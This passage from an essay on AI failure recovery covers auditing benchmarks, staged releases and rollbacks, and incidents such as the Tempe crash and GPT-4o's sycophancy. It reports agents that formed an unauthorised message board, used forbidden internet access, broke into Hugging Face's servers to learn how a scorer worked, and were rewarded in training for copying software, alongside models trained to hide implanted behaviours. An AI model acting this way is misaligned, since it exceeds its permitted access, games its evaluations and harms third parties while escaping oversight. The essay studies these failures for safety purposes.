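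*AuditBench* is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could write 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Investigations succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to complete.

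The results in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when these had also had the more effective training against confession. A behaviour that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than one learned in either of these ways.

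These agents usually produce a description of the behaviour, such as "this model recommends bottled water too often". That is valuable for detecting a fault that nobody has noticed, but the wholesaler's staff already know what is wrong with their order and need to find the cause. The investigator that searched for a hidden objective came closer to finding a cause, since it had to connect several odd behaviours with a single aim from training.

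In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to remove unwanted behaviour rather than only find it. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small language model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using what the other agents had found. A run ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving.

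The best methods reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on simulated conversations and tasks to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed or revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts,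 some of the winning score is probably due to luck.

The agents did not have to explain the failures, because each was given a description of the behaviour to change and was scored only on whether the behaviour became rarer and the model kept its general abilities. Of the methods proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user, which can work without anyone knowing why the model gave in. The methods against jailbreaks did use an existing explanation, because they edited an internal direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusals.

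It is also unclear whether the training removed the faults or only suppressed them. The results on the unseen benchmark suggest that the models learned more than how to pass particular tests. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement survives extensive further training, which might bring a suppressed behaviour back. Suppression could be good enough for a firm whose recovery window is closing. Forty-eight hours would fit within the three-day window for the yoghurt, but not the 24-hour window for the fish.

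That time starts only once benchmarks for the failure exist. Chen and colleagues used published benchmarks, which they validated at length, and they note that the agents would have none to use for new or rare failures. The wholesaler would have to build its test after the failure appeared on Monday. This might be quick for a wrong sales forecast, because past sales provide the right answers. But if the failure were a language model that sometimes misleads its users, writing a good test could take longer than the training.

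### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

A fast diagnosis can do harm if it is wrong and somebody acts on it. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. The real cause was a different program, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it solved the problem. An AI agent could make the same mistake in five minutes and start changing the database before anyone had checked the diagnosis.

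Whether an agent should act on its own diagnosis depends on how much money that would save if the diagnosis is right and lose if it is wrong. Suppose cancelling the chilled order saves the wholesaler €20,000 if the network is at fault, but empties the shelves and costs €50,000 if demand really has risen. With a diagnosis that is right 66% of the time, the average saving is 0.66 × 20,000 = €13,200 and the average loss is 0.34 × 50,000 = €17,000, so the agent should not cancel the order. If it could instead ask the dairies to hold the order for a day, and a mistake would cost only €5,000, the average loss would be €1,700 and the agent should act at once.

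The 66% figure is the average for GPT-5.5 with OpsHarness on OpenRCA and RCAEval, a benchmark in which researchers injected faults into three open-source systems. The model's first three suggestions included the correct cause in about 80% of cases. Staff can therefore improve their chances by checking the suggestions in turn, so a fast diagnosis is most valuable when it leaves time for these checks. If each check takes half an hour and does no harm, all three take an hour and a half, which fits easily within a three-day window. With 40 minutes left, staff can check only one, and the chance of finding the cause is 66%.

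### When the diagnosing model has the same fault

An AI system may be unable to diagnose a fault that it shares. When a compiler error made Claude drop the most likely word in August 2025, an engineer who asked Claude for help could have received an answer from a faulty server. Models can also share blind spots from training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research may make systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Developers would then trust a model that still has the fault.

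Chen and colleagues' study had some of this overlap, because Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these cases produced a reported result. The count excludes any cheating that the monitoring missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

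Checking the answer with a model from another company offers some protection against errors. If two models are each wrong 34% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, both are wrong in 34% of cases, and the second model adds confidence without catching any errors. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

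It is safer to test the diagnosis without relying on any model's judgement. If an agent blames Tuesday's update, the wholesaler can replay the failure on Monday's version. This works because the staff know roughly what a sensible order looks like. The warning about undetected errors applies mainly to research questions where people have no rough answer to compare with.

### When AI also shortens the recovery window

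Firms that use AI to investigate failures will probably also use it to place orders and release software, which may make failures spread faster. Under the exponential formula from the worked case, the chance of acting in time is L/(L + R), where L is the average time until the loss and R is the average response time. This chance depends only on the ratio of L to R, so it stays the same if both shrink by the same factor.

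AI is unlikely to shorten every step of the response equally. In the worked case, a firm that waited for an explanation of its network needed 246.5 hours to respond and had a 9% chance of saving its fish. If an AI system cut the explanation from 240 hours to 24, the response would take 30.5 hours and the chance would rise to 24 ÷ 54.5, or 44%. If automated ordering also cut the average window from 24 hours to 2.4, the chance would fall to 2.4 ÷ 32.9, or 7%. This is slightly worse than before AI, because detection, localisation, decision and rollback would still take 6.5 hours. The firm would gain from AI only if the average window stayed above about 3 hours.

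Faster explanation would also narrow the range of windows in which opacity decides the outcome, by lowering the upper limit from 246.5 hours to 30.5. But an AI system could probably explain an ordinary program faster too. If that explanation took 48 minutes instead of 8 hours, the lower limit would drop from 14.5 hours to 7.3. The fish's fixed 24-hour window would still fall between the two limits.

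Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect the ratio to get worse. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and studying one of these failures would take many runs of that length. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, AI systems might take over more of a supply chain before anyone can diagnose their failures much faster.

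However, a faster AI system does not always shorten the time available to diagnose a failure before it spreads. If the network places its orders in one second instead of one hour, the yoghurt still ships on Thursday, so there is no less time to catch a wrong order before then.

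## How fast failures of AI components spread

The wholesaler has until Thursday because the dairies' lorries run on a timetable. In other systems, the failure of a learned component can do its damage within seconds, or pass unnoticed into the next version of the model. How fast a failure spreads depends mostly on what it spreads through: a machine that the component controls, other software agents that act on its output, a model that many services share, or training data that contains the component's mistakes. The second premise, that the loss comes before the diagnosis, may hold for only some of these routes.

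### Direct control of a machine

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

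The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recovery window was shorter than 5.6 seconds because a car needs time to stop. The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and increased it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the brakes took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. A car that starts at 20 metres per second (45 mph) travels about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stops. It therefore has to start braking about 42 metres away, which is 2.1 seconds from impact at its starting speed. This left a recovery window of about 3.5 seconds, and the system recognised the emergency about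 0.9 seconds after it ended.

The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019, 611 days after the crash. That period overstates how long it took to explain the car's behaviour, because investigators also examined Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight of testing. Even an explanation that took an hour would have been about a thousand times too slow to prevent the crash.

A more readable system would not have saved the woman, because nobody could have found and changed a faulty rule in 3.5 seconds. Software that labels objects is usually a learned component, but NTSB investigators traced the wrong predictions to design decisions that Uber's engineers could have looked up. The system made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it dropped an object's history when the object's label changed. Uber has since corrected the loss of history. The investigators concluded that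 an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. An operator who saw a person in the road could have acted without knowing why the car was failing to react.

Investigations of self-driving car crashes take far longer than the crashes themselves. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The federal road-safety regulator opened an evaluation on 28 January 2026, and the NTSB opened its own investigation to determine the probable cause.

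### Chains of software agents

When one agent acts on another's output, a failure spreads as fast as the agents pass work to each other. Suppose the wholesaler has one agent that reads the forecast, one that writes the orders and one that books the lorries. If the first misreads 400 as 4,000, the lorries may be booked within a minute, and three systems will contain the wrong number before the yoghurt leaves on Thursday.

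*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines this kind of spread by tracking how likely each agent is to adopt a single false claim, such as "the dairy is closed on Friday", in each round of messages. The group reaches false consensus when the claim's coverage of the system stays above a set threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds.

This definition counts rounds, so the time in minutes depends on how long a round takes. Suppose one agent out of ten starts with the false claim and the number that hold it doubles every round. After three rounds, eight agents hold it. If false consensus requires 70% of the agents to hold the claim for two consecutive rounds, the group reaches it after the fourth round. With 20-second rounds, this takes 80 seconds. If the agents run one round a night, it takes four days, which would give staff time to notice.

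Errors can also disappear as they pass between components. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of two and three agents, in which each agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The chains of two produced 500 answers and the chains of three produced 750, or 250 runs of each. The researchers split every answer into separate claims, checked these with fixed rules and a language model, and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination (false or unsupported content). They also planted hallucinations in some chains to see whether later agents would repeat or correct them.

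The experiment's design gives later agents a good chance to catch a mistake, because they can go back to the original question. An ordering agent that receives only the number 4,000 has nothing to compare it with, so a chain built that way would probably pass on more errors than the chains in the experiment.

The share of errors that reach the end of a chain of agents depends heavily on how many each agent passes on. If three agents each independently pass on 80% of the errors they receive, 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the end. If a fourth agent checks the result and misses 30% of the remaining errors, 15% of the original errors get through.

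Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use measurements of single agents to predict the behavior of the whole system. They separately estimate how a workflow assembles an agent's input and how the agent handles errors in that input. They tested the method on three Qwen language models, six workflows, and ten knowledge and reasoning settings. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean the method ranked all the conditions correctly. A statistical model that predicted the results directly scored 0.47.

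The method could help engineers find the weakest agent before anything goes wrong, and Yu and colleagues also used it in controlled experiments to target recovery. However, engineers cannot work out the recovery window from a prediction of how far errors spread. They need to know how long each agent takes and which step cannot be undone, such as paying a supplier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

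The best-documented failure that spread between agents took days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attack came from agents based on an internal research model. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The times of the first and last actions come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and information about the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

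| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared OpenAI service, which becomes an improvised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents using the board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity has put the shared service out of action |
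| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erased the board; agents create a new one |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action in the attack |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last action, after Hugging Face's security team has cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation |
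| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish detailed reports |

In the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face, one agent found a way to get files from the company's servers, and hundreds of others were using it within hours (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on a message board and that 700 of these agents gradually joined the attack.

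Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. But as long as the agents shared what they learned, all of them could use a single success. The low success rate per action therefore gave the defenders little protection.

The attacking agents moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company detected the attack and stopped it within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models helped it pick out the important signals from its security records. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused this work because the log contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face has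 since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

OpenAI took longer to notice, even though the agents were running on its own infrastructure. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It identified its own agents as the attackers three days later, 11 days after their first action and a week after their last. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios.

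Some of OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs without recognising how serious they were. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board another team had observed in May. In a large organisation, people may therefore detect a problem several times before someone who can act on it finds out.

Detecting the failure earlier did not require interpreting the model's weights, because the agents wrote down their reasoning in plain English and sometimes noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. OpenAI already used software to monitor such reasoning elsewhere, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has also told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that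 a severe alert is false. If the estimate is right, the monitor and this rule would together have stopped the agents about a day before the breach, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after studying what the agents had done.

Explaining the attack took much longer. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood, who had some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They said that within hours of finding one another on the board, the agents had discovered how to produce the answer to any of their test problems without solving it properly, and that they wanted to make the scorer accept those answers. Early accounts had held that the agents were looking for the answers themselves. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found an answer, so the attack could not have raised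 the agents' scores.

This explanation appeared on 26 August, 48 days after the first action. The second premise is true of this case, since the damage took only days, much less time than the explanation. A readable component would not necessarily have prevented the damage, because OpenAI's security alert came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, when even an instant explanation would have been too late.

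### Many services that rely on one model

When a shared model fails, each service that depends on it fails the next time it uses the model. All of them can therefore fail within minutes, even if the failure doesn't spread from one service to another. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 was similarly fast, although it was caused by a data file rather than a model's weights. The first errors appeared on customers' websites 23 minutes after a database change.

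Sharing a model makes simultaneous failures far more likely, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 20 wholesalers each have a 1% chance of a badly wrong forecast in any week. If they use separate networks that fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same week is less than one in 700,000. If they all use the same network and it fails for everyone at once, the chance is 1%, which works out to about one such week every two years.

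Simultaneous failures can also shorten the time available for recovery. If one wholesaler orders too much yoghurt, the dairy may be able to sell the surplus to another, even after the lorries have left. If all 20 have ordered too much, nobody wants the surplus. Each firm looks moderately coupled on its own, but the slack it relies on disappears when the others need it too.

A shared failure may be easier or harder to detect. A supplier that received twenty complaints in one morning would quickly suspect its model. But a buyer who doubts the forecast might call a competitor, hear that its forecast has risen just as much, and conclude that demand really is going up.

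There is little evidence about how often failures spread this way. In their survey of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues found that only 23 of their 226 sources contributed anything on failures that cross from one system to another, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They caution that these counts measure what the literature covers, not how often incidents happen.

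They treat it as well established that infrastructure systems depend on one another and that failures can cascade through these dependencies. They call it only plausible that AI creates new connections and makes failures spread faster, and write that a compromised model "can" or "may" affect many operators at once. Their main example is a hypothetical assistant in an electricity control room that relies on a corrupted source.

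There is especially little evidence that AI failures spread faster than physical ones. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI failures may spread at automation speed, while physical ones take hours, but the only source they cite for this is a paper by Dubber and Lazar on the threat from military AI cyber agents. They recommend measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time operators need to interpret an alert. These measurements would show whether people can respond to these failures quickly enough.

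### Outputs that return as data

Failures spread most slowly through training. Suppose the wholesaler retrains its network every week on recent sales, and the network always predicts 5% less than the sales it has learned from. If customers want 400 crates a week, the shops first receive 380 and sell them all. The network then learns from sales of 380, so its next prediction is 361, and the one after that is 343. After 14 weeks the shops receive 195 crates, although demand has not changed.

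The retraining schedule determines how fast this happens. With weekly retraining, the order halves in about three months, but with nightly retraining it would halve in two weeks. The firm permanently loses some sales in every cycle, but it can stop further losses whenever it finds the problem. Under the weekly schedule, even a ten-day investigation would prevent most of the damage if somebody noticed the empty shelves early enough.

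Bad behaviour can also spread when a training program rewards it. OpenAI's goblin habit reached its next model this way, and the company found a more serious example while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI writes that training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July evaluations.

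The training runs began in May and June, so weeks passed between the rewards and the attack. Staff would have had time to examine and correct the rewards, but they discovered the trend only when they reviewed the records afterwards.

### Where the documented cases fall

Opacity determines the outcome only if there is enough time to explain a failure in a readable component but not one in a neural network. The table shows the result of this test for the cases with the clearest dates, including three from the published post-mortems. The Hugging Face attack appears twice because its result depends on when the failure began.

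| Failure | Time until the loss | Time until the explanation | Could a readable component have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage | None | About 2 hours | No, the loss was immediate |
| Tempe crash | 3.5 seconds | Up to 20 months | No, the window was too short |
| Hugging Face, from the first action on 9 July | About 2.5 days | 48 days | No, OpenAI noticed too late |
| Hugging Face, from the alert on 27 June | 14 days | 60 days | Possibly |
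| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Built up over 15 days | Up to 15 days | Possibly, for the later part |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Months, until the next model | About 5 months after OpenAI noticed | Possibly, but the harm was slight |

Three of these cases arguably involve an irreversible loss that a readable component would have prevented, but none clearly does. In Claude Code, a readable component would probably have failed more visibly and spared some users a week or more of poor work, but most of them could redo that work. The goblin habit did little harm.

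The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest candidate if the window began with the alert of 27 June. The staff on call knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board, and they had two weeks before the agents broke into another company's servers. They could have read an ordinary program's code to find out what else it might do, but they had no such way to learn what the agents would do next. They could still have stopped the evaluation that day without knowing this.

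It is also hard to say what would have counted as a readable component in this case. The wholesaler could replace its network with a simpler forecasting program and accept somewhat worse predictions, but OpenAI had no ordinary program that could do what its agents did. The time needed to explain the agents therefore can't be compared with the time needed to explain such a program.

Six entries, mostly from technology companies, are too few to show how often opacity determines the outcome. Systems are most likely to fall between the two limits when a wrong output causes a loss a day or more later, through a delivery, a payment or a production run. A firm that throws away a week's stock has little reason to publish the dates, so such losses may be more common than the record suggests.

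## Correcting a failure before its cause is known

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation without knowing what its agents would do next. This contradicts the argument's third premise, that nobody can correct a failure before diagnosing it. The premise does match a common description of how firms handle failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of incident reports from five cloud systems, lists four stages: detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis, and mitigation based on the diagnosed root cause. If a firm followed this order strictly, a network that took ten days to explain would go on doing harm for those ten days.

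The collection can't show how often engineers depart from that order. Companies wrote the reports after the incidents were over, and Tran and colleagues removed any report that lacked a root cause or a mitigation.

### What each response requires

The premise is plausible for repair, because people can rarely remove a fault without knowing where it is. Mitigation only has to stop or limit the harm, which often takes much less knowledge.

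| Response | Example at the wholesaler | The least that staff must know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stop automatic ordering and repeat last week's orders | That something is wrong | All the forecasts, including the good ones |
| Rollback | Return to last month's network | Which change to undo | Every improvement since then |
| Substitute | Order the average of recent sales | Which component is failing | Some accuracy |
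| Filter or instruction | Hold any order above three times the usual amount | Which behaviour is unwanted | Some correct orders, such as those before a holiday |
| Retraining | Correct the training data and train again | Usually an explanation, at least of what went wrong in training | The time it takes to find that explanation |

A shutdown doesn't require localisation, which took 2 of the 6.5 hours in the worked case with the fish. If a shutdown is as quick to carry out as a rollback, the staff would finish after 4.5 hours. Retraining would normally have to wait for the ten-day explanation, but the AI agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study reduced sycophancy by retraining a model without finding out why it flattered people.

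Knowing more about a failure usually lets staff respond with less disruption. If they know only that the orders are wrong, they have to stop all of them. Once they know that only chilled food is affected, they can hold those orders and let the rest through. An explanation might let them correct a single sales record and keep everything else. It is worth looking for, but they can stop the lorries without it as long as they have something safe to fall back on.

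### Plans that work for many causes

Engineers who cannot prepare for every cause often prepare for effects instead. Many of the Space Launch System's more than 16,000 failure modes produce the same effect, and a monitor that detects the effect doesn't need to distinguish between them. Johnson and colleagues report that the failure modes yield about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission and so endanger the crew. Many of these scenarios are similar enough to be analyzed together, which leaves little more than 100 cases. Every abort trigger leads to the same response, and the rocket can abort only once, so it makes no difference if a second monitor detects a different problem a moment later.

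Similarly, the wholesaler's limit on order size stops an order for 4,000 crates whether the number comes from the network's weights, a corrupt sales record or a date in the wrong format.

Nobody has a list of failure modes for a trained network, but a monitor can still check whether the system behaves as people expect. Johnson and colleagues call this anomaly detection and regard finding failures that nobody predicted as its main purpose. Because nobody predicted these failures, engineers can't use known failure modes to work out how effective anomaly detection will be. The wholesaler can set its limit without knowing what might go wrong inside the network, but it can't calculate in advance what share of failures the limit will catch.

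Operators can also shut down a nuclear plant if they see the effects of a failure but can't identify its cause. Johnson and colleagues would count this as a loss of service without a threat to life or property, although cooling has to continue after the chain reaction stops. Shutting down or aborting causes the same loss when the alarm is false. For example, a faulty sensor that triggers an abort ends a mission in which nothing else was wrong. Accurate detection therefore matters more when people can act with less knowledge of the failure.

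*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on running large computer systems, gives similar advice for online services. In a major outage, it advises engineers to first make the system work as well as it can, and to ignore any instinct to start by looking for the root cause. They might send traffic to a group of machines that still works or switch off some functions. If a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the whole system can be better than letting it continue. The chapter compares this with the training of pilots, who learn that in an emergency they must keep flying the aeroplane before they troubleshoot.

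Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, explains how to prepare for correcting failures before their causes are known. A generic mitigation is an action that helps in many kinds of outage and that people can take before they fully understand the current one. Her examples include rollback, adding capacity, blocking a user whose requests cause crashes, and "draining", which means moving traffic away from a failing site. She argues that building such tools is far easier than speeding up the search for causes.

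Staff still need to diagnose a failure enough to recognise what kind it is. Suppose a new release causes errors at one site. If engineers correctly locate the errors and drain that site, but don't know that the release caused them, the same errors may appear half an hour later when the next site receives the release.

Mace also warns that far too many teams believe they can roll back safely and learn otherwise during an outage. To roll back, the wholesaler needs a copy of last month's weights, software that can still run them, and sales data in the format that the older network takes as input. If a supplier has renamed its products since then, the rollback may produce a second set of wrong orders. Staff would discover such problems with little disruption if they practised a rollback every few months.

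### How engineers ended failures in AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, when many of these services were new. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all incidents by changing code, because writing, testing and releasing a correction takes too long when a service is down. They rolled back a change in 15.2% of incidents and used ad hoc measures in 22.4%, such as slowing down requests from a customer who was overloading the service. In another 19.7%, the service recovered by itself. In the remaining 35%, engineers changed settings or infrastructure, or a customer or partner solved the problem.

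These figures show that engineers often stop a failure without repairing the code. They are weaker evidence that engineers do so without knowing the cause. The study included only incidents that eventually received a detailed root-cause analysis, and the published shares do not separate incidents explained before mitigation from those explained afterward. Chen and colleagues do write that engineers may be unfamiliar with the root cause when they use ad hoc measures, and that they treat the symptom first.

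Incidents in Microsoft's AI services took 1.12 units of time to mitigate on average, against 0.65 for its other cloud services. Microsoft withheld the real times, so the length of a unit is unknown. Every type of mitigation took longer in the AI services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding root causes.

Much of the difference may have other causes. People rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of other incidents, and their reports more often went to the wrong team first. Nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview. The five categories of root cause are infrastructure, configuration, code, customers' use of the service and operating errors, so there is no category for faults in the model's weights. Such faults may have been rare, or engineers may have recorded them under another category.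 In either case, the longer times do not measure how hard it is to explain a network.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 in the Microsoft systems that run AI models for customers. It lists invalid weights as a possible cause, but its breakdown of the incidents includes none with that cause. Engineers ended 28% of the incidents with an urgent change to code or settings. They added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and rerouted traffic in 4.5%. In 48% they only watched the system, typically because the problem was temporary.

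Automatic alarms detected about 74% of these incidents before customers reported them. This suggests that monitoring may have improved, but the two studies cover different services and count differently.

In this study, a quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the increase to manual work, mainly urgent code changes. In both months, at least three-quarters of the incidents would have fit within the yoghurt's three-day window, but at least a quarter would have exceeded the fish's 24-hour window. The 6.5 hours in the worked case may therefore be optimistic, and a firm can still correct a failure too late even if it does not wait for an explanation.

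Data from Meta suggest that partial knowledge of a failure's cause speeds up mitigation. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates incidents in the company's recommendation and ranking software and leaves the choice of mitigation to people. The system identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored and gave a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60%. When engineers used it, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter on teams that had supplied it with their own procedures and 0–10% shorter on other teams. Ghosh and colleagues caution that the comparison was not randomized, so the assisted incidents may have been easier or better staffed.

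Diviner did worse on failures in how Meta publishes and manages its models. It found the exact cause in 38% of these and a useful direction in 46%. It lacked a record connecting a particular model version with the effects that engineers saw, which staff also need to decide which version to roll back. Better records of when each model was in use would probably shorten the response to these failures more than a better method of reading weights would.

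### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, before it could fully explain why the update had made the model sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff followed users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

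OpenAI thus limited the harm with a quick response while it prepared a slower and more thorough one. Staff had to be able to describe the unwanted behaviour before they could write the instruction, and they had to know that it began with the update before they could roll back.

OpenAI published a fuller analysis on 2 May, four days after the rollback began, and still called it an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so nobody had to work out first which of them had caused the problem. It also removed whatever the update had improved, such as the model's use of more recent data.

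This is strong evidence against the third premise, because the fault came from training and was of the kind that is hardest to interpret. But the response was not fast enough to prevent all harm, since a rollback can't undo what people did on the model's encouragement over those days. Detection took about half the time between the end of the release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it. A faster explanation after the release would not have shortened the time to detection.

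For a rollback or a switch to a substitute, only detection, localisation, decision and corrective action have to fit into the recovery window, W. A shutdown does not need localisation. The time needed to explain the failure matters only if the network's opacity also delays one of these steps, as it sometimes did at Anthropic.

### Staged release

A firm can also give itself more time by exposing fewer people or orders to a new model at first. Suppose the wholesaler supplies 200 shops, a faulty network wastes €100 of food per shop per day, and a loss above €10,000 would do the firm lasting damage. If the firm uses the new network for all the shops at once, the loss grows by €20,000 a day and the recovery window is half a day. If it starts with ten shops, the loss grows by €1,000 a day and the window is ten days.

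Detection also becomes slower, because there are fewer failures to notice. Suppose each affected shop has a one in ten chance of complaining on any day, and staff investigate after five complaints. With 200 shops, staff receive about 20 complaints a day and start investigating after about six hours. With ten shops, they receive about one a day and start after about five days. In both cases, the firm has lost about €5,000 by then.

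The advantage of the staged release comes after detection. If the rest of the response takes one day, it costs another €20,000 with 200 shops but only €1,000 with ten. With the full release, the response takes 1.25 days and the window is half a day, so the firm suffers the lasting damage. With the staged release, the response takes six days but the window is ten days, so the firm avoids that damage.

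A staged release also makes the fault easier to locate. If orders go wrong in the ten shops with the new network but not in the other 190, the cause is unlikely to be the weather or a national holiday, which would affect them all. The staff can suspect the new network without having looked inside it. They should choose the ten shops at random, because if all ten were by the sea, a hot weekend would affect their orders more than those of the other shops.

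These methods help only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but it judged the trial by measures such as ratings and usage, and people tend to like answers that flatter them. The trial limited exposure but didn't reveal the failure. The company has since said it may add an "alpha" phase before some releases, in which volunteers give direct feedback. A trial can also be too short. If the wholesaler's network fails only before Christmas, a three-week trial in October won't reveal the failure.

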